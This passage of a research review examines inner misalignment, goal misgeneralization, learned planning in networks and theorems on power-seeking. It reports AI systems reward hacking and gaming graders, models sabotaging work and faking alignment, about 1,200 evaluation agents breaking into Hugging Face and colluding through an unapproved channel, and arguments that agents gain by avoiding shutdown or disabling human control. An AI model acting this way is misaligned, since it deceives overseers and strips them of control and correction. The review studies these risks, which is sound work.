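These ranges overlap. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that both match the observations:

| | A works | B works | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients | 40% | 60% | B |
| On the drug, according to one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% | B |
| On the drug, according to the other | 80% | 40% | A |

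An observer who knew the AI's goal and had unlimited records of its decisions still could not predict which treatment it would choose. The prediction improves as the new situation gets closer to the old one. If 90% of patients had already been at the fixed level, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 90% to 100% for B and 45% to 55% for A, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

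The result concerns what can be inferred from behaviour alone, when the system could have any beliefs that fit that behaviour. Researchers who know something about how networks tend to generalize might infer more, and they can also run the new test, as Langosco and colleagues did with the wall. But they can only run tests that are safe to fail. The argument for catastrophe depends most on situations that nobody wants to try for real, such as one where a system could escape correction.

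### Measuring goals in language models

Recent work on language models has tried to separate what a model can do from what it tries to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities towards a goal that it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

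Researchers tested eight models by having them stack blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, and could measure each block as often as it liked with a slightly unreliable ruler. To estimate the model's full ability, the researchers separately asked it to measure single blocks, then calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully during the real task. If random towers averaged 14 cm, careful measuring would give 18 cm and the model actually built 17 cm, its goal-directedness would be 3/4, because it achieved 3 cm of a possible 4 cm gain.

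Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but did not. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the metric reflects a stable property. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, but did not bring it close to its full ability.

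Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short, a goal that would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A low score could therefore mean that a model has weak goals, or that it has a different goal and pursues it well. To detect goal misgeneralization, researchers would also need to guess the unintended goal and score the model on it.

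Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and an observer can always divide the goal more finely. They argue that a measurement shows only how well a chosen model of goals fits the system. They also doubt that looking inside would help, since different systems can pursue the same goal by different means. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the networks' parameters which task each had learned, and did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about larger systems, because they tried only two kinds of classifier, one linear and one non-linear, on raw parameters, while researchers usually study a network's activity as it runs. The point about the mouse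 is stronger, but it matters less in practice, because someone who wants to protect the cheese doesn't need to know the exact goal if all the candidates predict that the mouse will take it.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the most pointed criticism of current practice. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they did not estimate how often apt combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

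Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in studies that rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions and describe models as if they had human motives. One study of chess-playing models counted unexpected moves as cheating because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might just have played badly. They also suggest replacing a menacing story with a dull one. A model told to recommend one dessert, but given information that another is better, may waver between them, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. They also compare a language model to an actor, whose betrayals on stage are little evidence of how the actor will behave at home.

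The CoinRun experiments hold up fairly well against these criticisms because the reward was known, the agents played many levels, and the invisible coin served as a control. The wall test also compared two explanations that predicted different results. The comparison with an actor is a bigger problem for language models, which can adopt a different character with each prompt.

### Three conclusions of different strength

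The claim that behaviour establishes inner misalignment may refer to any of three conclusions. The most modest is that a system competently did something other than pursue the intended goal. The game experiments support this well. The agents were visibly skilled and had learned from a correct reward, but they did badly by that reward in new levels. We can tell that the CoinRun agent was not going for the coin without knowing exactly what goal it had. The main uncertainty is whether it was capable of going for the coin. This is likely, because agents trained with a few randomly placed coins learned to do so, but Langosco and colleagues trained those agents that way from the start instead of briefly retraining the original ones.

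The evidence is mixed for the stronger conclusion that one goal predicts what the system will do across further shifts. "Move right" still predicted the agent's behaviour in the test with the wall, and Brown and Young's scores predicted most of their agents' choices between held-out pairs of objects. But "pursues yellow things" would have failed to predict the behaviour of many of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained, and the shutdown experiments show how much a small change in wording can matter. A goal can summarise one agent's behaviour well over a certain range of situations, and researchers have to find that range by testing. Inner misalignment in the broad sense requires at least some of this predictive success, because doing one odd thing once does not amount to pursuing a goal.

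The strongest conclusion is that the system represents the goal internally. Behaviour alone cannot show this, since a table of moves could act the same way, so researchers have to look inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for such a representation in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid and had to walk to a goal square. The researchers recorded activity inside the network and trained a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the map from it. On average, the probe placed the goal less than two steps from its true position. Of the model's wrong moves, 58% would have been right on the reconstructed map, so many of its mistakes look like sensible steps towards a goal whose position it had slightly wrong. That figure was 88% on grids with few walls but 37% in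 full mazes, where there are fewer right moves to match by luck.

The map that the probe found may not steer the model, however. When the researchers altered a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the map itself or just before the model's answer, and the researchers regard the causal link as unproven. The goal was also written in the prompt, so it is not surprising that the model recorded its position. The experiment does not show how a network would store a goal that it had picked up by accident in training. In CoinRun, the critic contained an estimate of what was valuable, but the actor ran straight past the place with the highest estimated value. Inner misalignment in the strict sense requires an objective inside the system and a search that uses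 it, and the game experiments do not establish either.

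## How strong an assumption internal search is today

Avoiding the assumption of internal search strengthens an argument only if there was reason to doubt that assumption. In 2019 there was plenty, because nobody could point to a trained network that searched for ways to reach a goal of its own. Researchers have since looked inside several networks and found something close to this kind of search in a puzzle-solving agent, weaker forms of planning in a chess network and a language model, and competing goals in an agent that misgeneralizes.

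The 2019 definition requires a system to compare alternatives using an internal objective. A chess player who works out what follows from one move is looking ahead, but is searching only if they compare that move with others.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-built tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, studies the network without the tree search. The network takes in a position and gives every legal move a probability in one pass through its 15 layers. Even so, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether heuristics alone could explain how well it plays.

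The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. The network keeps separate information about each square of the board, so they could replace the activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered position. They then measured how much less the network favoured the correct move. The effect was especially large for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activity in the tenth layer was enough, on average, to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive of the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle, the equivalent fall was from 50% to 37%.

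They also trained a probe to predict the player's following move from the network's activity. It was right in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, but only along a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search, so their results do not meet the 2019 definition. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network considers several possible sequences and handles information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot with the position. That is closer to search. Chess may be an unusually favourable case for finding search, because this network learned by imitating the choices of an earlier version that used tree search.

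A later study found that the network can look ahead normally and still not choose the winning move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles selected by the same rules. Look-ahead still worked normally in the forgotten puzzles. The network represented the winning continuation, and it favoured the correct later moves once the first move was made for it.

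The late layers, however, favoured safe play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed its activity away from safety-related concepts, it solved 71.7% of them. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's separate output for the chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move the network preferred.

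The CoinRun agent's actor and critic disagreed in a similar way. Hubinger and colleagues expected a mesa-optimizer to act directly on its objective. In Leela's network, however, look-ahead is one of several influences, and anyone who treated it as the network's decision rule would predict thousands of moves incorrectly.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

The best evidence for learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent cannot pull boxes back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned from reward alone, without a built-in planner or model of the game. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

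The researchers trained probes to detect, for each square of the board, whether the agent's network represented a future push of a box from that square, and in which direction. The predicted pushes joined up into routes from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. If a route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting.

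To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity so that it represented the long route as the plan. Altering the final layer's activity made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random alterations of similar size. The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans is weaker, since it rests mainly on examples in which the agent appears to notice a problem and revise a route.

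Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further by reading the connections of a similar network. It stores its plans in "path channels", grids of numbers laid over the board. A high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps caused a 57.6% drop in the share of levels solved, while erasing the other 37 channels caused a drop of only 10.5%. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

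1. It puts positive values next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Learned connections extend each path one square at a time, preferring to go straight on.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. If two paths lead away from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist and that this network is one. They are right on a fair reading of the 2019 definition. The network produces alternative paths, discards the ones that fail and chooses between the rest by values that spread from the targets. It therefore compares routes by a standard of its own, which neither a bottle cap nor Barnett's lander does, although one could object that the objective is not very explicit because no single part of the network scores complete plans.

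The standard even differs slightly from the base objective. Training deducted 0.1 points per step, so a longer route should have been worth less, but the path values do not reflect length. The network tends to choose short routes only because a short path connects to its target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. If the path values are the mesa-objective, this is inner misalignment in the strict sense, though very mild. Most of the difference disappears if the objective also includes the way the paths grow.

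It is less clear how far such a search carries over to new situations. Bush and colleagues' agent still formed plans when they added boxes or made walls appear in the middle of a level. But Taufeeque and colleagues' network had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and to get it to solve a 40-by-40 board, they strengthened the connections that extend its paths. Both networks also had a helpful design, with internal grids that match the board and several rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another kind of network and another game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

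### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models produce text one piece at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, often comes up with possible rhymes before it starts a line of poetry, rather than improvising one when it reaches the end. For example, after a line ending in "grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line.

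Suppressing these features and strengthening one for "green" made the model more likely to end the line with "green". This worked only at the line break and had no effect a few words later, which suggests that the model selects a word at the line break.

They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The other poems may have involved no planning, or the method may have missed it. The method relies on an approximate copy of the model and gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their examples are selected successes.

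Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses earlier words to fit a later one, which is planning in a modest sense but does not clearly meet the 2019 definition. The Sokoban network extends each path to check where it leads, but the rhyme experiments do not show Haiku testing the line that each candidate word would require. The sound of "grab it" could simply activate several rhyming words, and the most strongly activated one is used. Haiku is also far less capable than the models of late 2026, so these results are poor evidence of what those models *cannot* do internally.

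### The maze network that misgeneralizes

Unlike the chess network, the Sokoban agents and Haiku, the network studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was chosen because it had the wrong goal. It was one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze.

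Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a junction. The agent went to the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "go to the corner" is a poor description of its goal. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as the distance from the junction to the cheese, predicted the agent's choice 82.4% of the time.

The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese still affected the agent's choice after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. The agent cannot walk through walls, so if it were planning the shortest route, only the number of steps should matter. It seems instead to be attracted to cheese that looks close.

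About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Copying their activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the junction in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising one of the 32,768 values at that point in the network often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. This did not work everywhere, and moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

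Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. They located a record of the cheese's position inside the network, but not a process that compares routes. On this evidence, the network does not meet the 2019 definition. It looks more like Barnett's switch-case agent, with features of the maze determining which target it heads for.

This result comes closest to showing that goal misgeneralization can happen without search, but it is not proof. The agent must find its way through unfamiliar mazes somehow, and it could be searching in a part of the network that the researchers did not trace. The result also makes it harder to replace the mesa-objective with a single behavioural goal, since this agent appears to have at least two.

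### Why competence requires a model of the world

The experiments leave open whether more capable agents must plan. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove the slightly weaker result that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices.

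In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and P is the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. Someone gives the agent a goal made up of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then the hall", possibly with alternatives. The depth, n, is the number of subgoals it may have to achieve in sequence. The failure rate, δ, limits how far the agent falls short, so that its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is limited by

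|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the true probability is 0.5 and the failure rate is 10%, the estimate is off by at most about 0.075 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and by at most about 0.024 for one that can handle goals of depth 1,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a robot will push a door that sometimes sticks, and its goal is to win a bet on how many times the door opens in 100 pushes. Before pushing, it raises its left arm to bet on at most k times or its right arm to bet on more than k. A competent robot chooses the likelier bet, so if it raises its right arm for small values of k and switches to the left at about 70, the door must open on roughly 70% of pushes. Similar bets about every state and action reveal the whole model.

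Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment, that the rules never change, that it can get from any state to any other, and that it does not act randomly. They also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's condition by failing completely at some goals, and still recovered models with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose actions partly at random, though the theorem for random choice requires a failure rate below one half. The exception is agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, since Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect at its task while its choices reveal nothing about P.

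A world model predicts what an action would lead to, but a search also has to propose several actions and rank the results. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, if the giant table that Filan imagined on AXRP listed a good action for every goal and every history, a researcher could offer it the bets about the door and recover an accurate model, even though the table never predicts anything.

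The theorem also does not help identify an unintended goal. It takes the goal as given and recovers the model, so it applies equally to an agent that later uses its knowledge to pursue a different goal.

Still, the theorem makes the 2019 assumption easier to believe, because training that has already produced an accurate model of the world has less to add before it produces a planner. It also partly supports Hubinger's reply to Barnett that seriously dangerous capabilities would need optimization. A lander with three fixed rules could not manage varied, long-term goals, because it contains too little information about what its actions lead to. But the theorem requires only that knowledge, not the search Hubinger had in mind.

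### Planning in written reasoning

Much of this investigation is unnecessary for current language-model agents, because they write out their reasoning before and between actions. In it, they break a task into steps, consider options and change course when something fails. For example, when researchers trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120b on coding tasks in 2026, the model would think about how to solve a problem, write something like "but we can cheat", think at length about ways of cheating, and then try one. The researchers could see from this text, without using a probe, that the model was choosing actions by their expected results.

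Whether this meets the 2019 definition depends on what counts as the system. A single pass through the network may contain no search, but the agent as a whole, including the text it writes and reads back, can compare plans by a stated criterion. Often that criterion comes from the user, so it is hardly a goal that training instilled. The case for calling the criterion a mesa-objective is stronger if the agent judges its plans by something nobody asked for, such as getting a high score by any means. Either way, an argument based on the fact that these agents plan needs no claim about their weights.

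However, a model can take a necessary step in its reasoning without writing it down, so the text is not a complete record. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin" without mentioning Texas, though its features for Texas were active. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This example involves only a short chain of reasoning.

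A model may also write reasoning to fit a conclusion. In a maths example from Anthropic's work on Claude, the model settled on the number its calculation should reach and then worked out steps to reach it. Or a model may fail to carry out a stated intention, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro planned to measure its blocks more than once but did not.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. When the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on tasks where they could cheat, it found that a penalty for drifting too far from the original model led to unfaithful reasoning. Kimi K2.5, given the same kind of training as GPT-OSS 120b in 2026, also learned to cheat, but the researchers never saw it write that it was going to. A written plan to cheat, followed by cheating, is therefore strong evidence of planning, but a transcript with no such plan is much weaker evidence that the model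 didn't plan.

### Unintended goals in current language models

Some recent cases in systems that people use look like the first step of the argument for catastrophe. Most of them begin with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the most worrying of these results in 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding, where it sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to be aligned.

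Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, describe two of the tests. One describes a chance for the model to disable the system that monitors it, and the other describes a chance to frame a colleague to gain more power over company resources. Neither gives the model tools to carry out its choice. So MacDiarmid and colleagues' conclusion depends on what the model wrote and chose in staged situations, not on a goal that anyone found inside it.

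The model may not have had a single wrong goal. Tagade and colleagues trained three models on narrow, bad material such as risky financial advice, and the models also misbehaved on unrelated subjects. When asked 100 times who they were, most gave many different answers, and nearly all became no better than chance at recognising their own writing. The researchers interpret this as a well-behaved character breaking down, rather than the model adopting a coherent bad one. Their models learned from examples instead of rewards, so the same may not be true of a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

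The 2026 experiment with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b had a different outcome from Anthropic's. The researchers trained both models on a varied set of coding tasks that could be gamed, without telling them how. Both came to cheat often, and the cheating spread to some unfamiliar tasks. But both scored close to zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests of wider misbehaviour, except that Kimi occasionally failed the monitoring test, as it had before training. Even when the researchers told the models during training that cheating was completely unacceptable, the models learned to ignore the instruction without developing wider misbehaviour.

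Here the researchers inferred the goal mainly from actions, helped by GPT-OSS's unusually frank reasoning. They argued that a model with a general drive for reward should improve on any test whose score it can game. But the models did much better on tests that resembled their training, and on other tests they often failed to look for ways to game the score. The best explanation seemed to be that the models had a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. This is a sensible test because it uses the proposed goal to predict behavior. However, nearly all the training tasks involved software, and longer or better training might have produced a more general drive.

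Nobody knows why the results differ. The documents about cheating, the variety of tasks, or the models themselves may have mattered. The models' earlier training could also play a part, as it did in Brown and Young's mazes. One reader of the 2026 experiment said that several other groups had tried to produce wider misbehaviour through reward hacking, failed, and never published. If so, the published record makes the effect look more common than it is.

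These experiments are also imperfect examples of goal misgeneralization. The training tasks rewarded cheating, so a model that cheats on similar tasks has learned what its score favoured, and the fault is in the base objective. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, learned from a correct reward. The experiments resemble that case only where the misbehaviour spread to situations in which nothing had rewarded it.

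The most serious case happened outside a planned study of misalignment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, and the safety organization Redwood Research investigated the agents' aims, and Greenblatt (2026) summarizes their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had communicated through an unapproved channel, and some coordinated over several days to get the scoring system to accept cheating. Their main motive appeared to be finding out how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

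The investigators inferred this motive from the agents' actions, their messages to one another and their written reasoning. Days of coordinated work towards one end are strong evidence of planning, whatever the weights contain, but weaker evidence about the goal behind the planning. The agents may have been pursuing a high score for its own sake, or trying to complete what they took to be the task while disregarding its limits. Both goals would lead to much the same behaviour in this evaluation, but they could lead to very different behaviour in unscored work.

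## Which steps towards catastrophe still hold without internal search

Behavioural evidence mostly supports the first step towards catastrophe, that a system has the wrong goal. The remaining steps are that it pursues this goal competently in new situations, seeks power over people, and avoids correction until it is too late. Internal search would help explain all of these remaining steps. Without it, a system might still plan in another way, such as by writing down several options and choosing the one with the best expected result. Or it might not plan at all and have only habits that scored well in training.

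Shah and colleagues' story describes a coding system whose goal is to get people to click "merge". Such a system could work in any of these ways. A searching version would compare plans inside its network. A writing version would instead work out plans in text and follow the one it expected to get the most clicks. A habitual version would only have learned to do things that made people click in training, such as adding tidy comments and reassuring summaries.

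### Competence in new situations

Paul Christiano has pointed out that training by small adjustments can make part of a network intelligent only if that part does something during training. To do harm competently later, the network must therefore use abilities that training built, in conditions where they now lead to bad outcomes. The online discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* quotes this passage and draws from it the reassuring conjecture that if a situation is so unfamiliar that an agent is no longer aligned, the agent will not act intelligently there either.

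The person who proposed the conjecture already saw a possible exception. A network could have parts that are each good at one task, and a situation that is new to the whole agent might be familiar to those parts. An agent that had learned to fight for one army might then defect to another and still fight well. One commenter rejected the conjecture outright. He or she agreed that the machinery must have worked in training and does much the same thing afterwards, but saw no reason why it should still be aimed at the same goal. Another commenter thought the abstractions an agent's alignment depends on could fail sooner than those its abilities depend on.

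Christiano's point limits habitual systems much more than planners. A habitual system must have practised each useful response, or something close to it, but a planner that has practised planning can apply it to things that training never contained. The searching and writing versions of the coding system could combine what they know about programming, security and people into a scheme they had never tried as a whole, while the habitual version could only write more reassuring summaries.

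Habits can still generalize widely. Ngo and colleagues mention that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. This does not seem to require planning. It also fits Christiano's point, because the model had presumably learned some French from the text it was trained on earlier. Few situations are entirely new to a network trained on a large part of the internet.

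A system that acts from habit gets stuck when a new obstacle calls for a response it has never practised, as Barnett's lander would at a tall rock. Hubinger's view is that dangerous competence needs optimization. Because of this limit on habit, his view is more plausible for a long scheme, in which each step depends on the one before, than for a simple task that a system repeats in many places.

### From useful power to sought power

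Thorstad finds two claims in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would make agents with a wide range of goals more likely to achieve them. The second is that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. The second claim follows from the first only if something leads agents to pursue things that would help them achieve their goals.

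A system that plans has a reason to get more computers if it predicts that they will lead to more clicks. The prediction can happen outside the network. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) gives the example of a language model inside planning software such as AutoGPT, which may reason that the best way to make sure it finishes its task is to keep running. A habitual system makes no such prediction, so the later usefulness of power does not affect what it does now.

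Training can also produce power-seeking by rewarding it directly. Ngo and colleagues note that many real tasks require resources, so training might consistently reinforce acquiring them. Negative feedback would not necessarily remove the tendency, because a system might still earn rewards by seeking power where nobody was watching closely. The agent that kept collecting keys it could not use is a small example of a learned tendency to acquire resources.

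A habit like this extends only to kinds of power-seeking that resemble those rewarded in training. A system rewarded for reserving spare computers may reserve too many, but the habit gives it no reason to start bribing officials.

### The theorem on optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put the argument about power on a mathematical footing. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. They define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

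POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

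Turner and colleagues count reward functions to show that optimal agents *tend* to choose power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so going right is best in two thirds of cases. With 1,000 different outcomes on the right instead of two, going right would be best in 1,000 out of every 1,001 cases.

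The general theorem requires a symmetry in the environment. Roughly, the options after one choice must include a copy of the options after the other. The choice between shutting down and staying on often meets this condition, because shutdown is a single state the agent can never leave, while staying on keeps many other states within reach. For an agent that maximizes long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is then optimal under most reward functions.

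The theorem does not require internal search, because a giant table that listed the best action for every state would also be an optimal policy. But it assumes optimal behaviour instead, which is an even stronger assumption. A habitual system would need to have learned the best response to every situation, including one in which somebody tries to switch it off.

The result also falls well short of showing that agents would dominate others. The same theory suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

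### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimal behaviour and consider any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as the rewards for different outcomes. Suppose the values in each setting that leads to death can be rearranged to give n settings that lead to survival, with no survival setting counted twice. The procedure is then retargetable from death to survival, and at least n times as many settings favour survival as favour death.

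Some very crude procedures are retargetable. One takes a number from 1 to 6 and makes Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. Another ignores its settings and picks one of the three outcomes at random, so Pac-Man survives two times out of three. A procedure that always picks death is not retargetable. Retargetability therefore requires no search, and a procedure can choose an outcome without planning.

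The random procedure, however, selects a final outcome. Turner and Tadepalli compare a larger version of it to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random. Even if the driver doesn't care where the car goes, they have to know how to get there, and the theorem assumes this ability.

In Turner and Tadepalli's main example, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts on a platform and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose every action except going down leads to death. A procedure that picks an action at random kills the player four times out of five. A procedure that picks a final outcome at random, and then takes the actions that lead to it, will almost always go down, because nearly all outcomes require staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli therefore find a procedure less concerning if it is retargetable only over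 actions, though they add that it is also less useful.

Training may select an agent's habits for the outcomes they produce, even if the agent itself does not choose between outcomes. Suppose training rewards an agent for the items it holds at the end of a game, with a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. If the trained agent takes the key and stays, the key must earn more reward than the sword. If the two rewards were swapped, training would produce an agent that leaves to get the sword, and this agent might act from habit alone.

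Changing the values of the items can affect what the agent learns only if it finds the sword during training. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, does not explore well enough to train an agent that leaves the first room, so the change makes no difference. Likewise, training could give a habitual system the habits it needs to take power over people only if something similar had happened in training and been rewarded.

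Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not require internal search, but they use the idea to explain why the theorem might apply to advanced AI. Citing Hubinger and colleagues, they speculate that a highly capable agent may be optimizing "internally represented goals over its model of the environment".

### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' theorem concerns agents that avoid shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs agents that pursue so much power that humanity permanently loses control. An agent with more options is in a better position to pursue its goals, but those goals could include helping people or saving the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer other agents to interact with.

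He also describes a trick that would let developers make AI safe if counting outcomes were a good guide to behaviour. They would replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave, and then tell the agent about it. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much the same, but then the number of states on each side was never a good reason to expect it to avoid shutdown.

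Thorstad's other objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards does not show what the agent itself will do. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he is lucky not to be one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, a crime is best in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements, but he is no more likely to commit one.

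This seems to be the most serious of his objections, because the theorem doesn't cover how an agent gets its goal. Goal misgeneralization could help here, since it gives a reason to think that training leaves some of an agent's values undetermined. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) take this approach in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the set of goals consistent with the training rewards and assume that the agent learns one of them. They then prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that an agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

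Krakovna and Kramar's result partly answers Thorstad, but it still assumes that the agent has a goal and acts on it in the new situation. The maze network fits this assumption poorly, because it went for the cheese or the corner depending on the layout. The goals in the set also need not be equally likely, because training may strongly favour some over others.

### Avoiding correction

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) gives a more direct argument that an agent has a reason to avoid correction, without counting reward functions. Suppose that fully achieving a goal is worth 100 to an agent, and that there is a 10% chance that people will cancel the goal before the agent makes any progress. The expected value is then 90, so removing people's ability to cancel is worthwhile if doing so reduces the value the agent achieves by less than 10. This applies to a very wide range of goals. Even an agent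 that wanted people to be well would have a reason to disable their control over it, as long as it could do so without harming them.

Clark judges whether an agent is goal-directed by its behaviour, so the argument does not require internal search. But the agent must be able to reason about its own goals and plan by comparing the expected results of its options. It must also regard its goal as settled and see no benefit in being corrected, since an agent that was unsure what it should be doing might prefer to leave people in control. Clark acknowledges, in response to Gallow, that we cannot predict that an agent will act on the incentive without knowing how strong it is.

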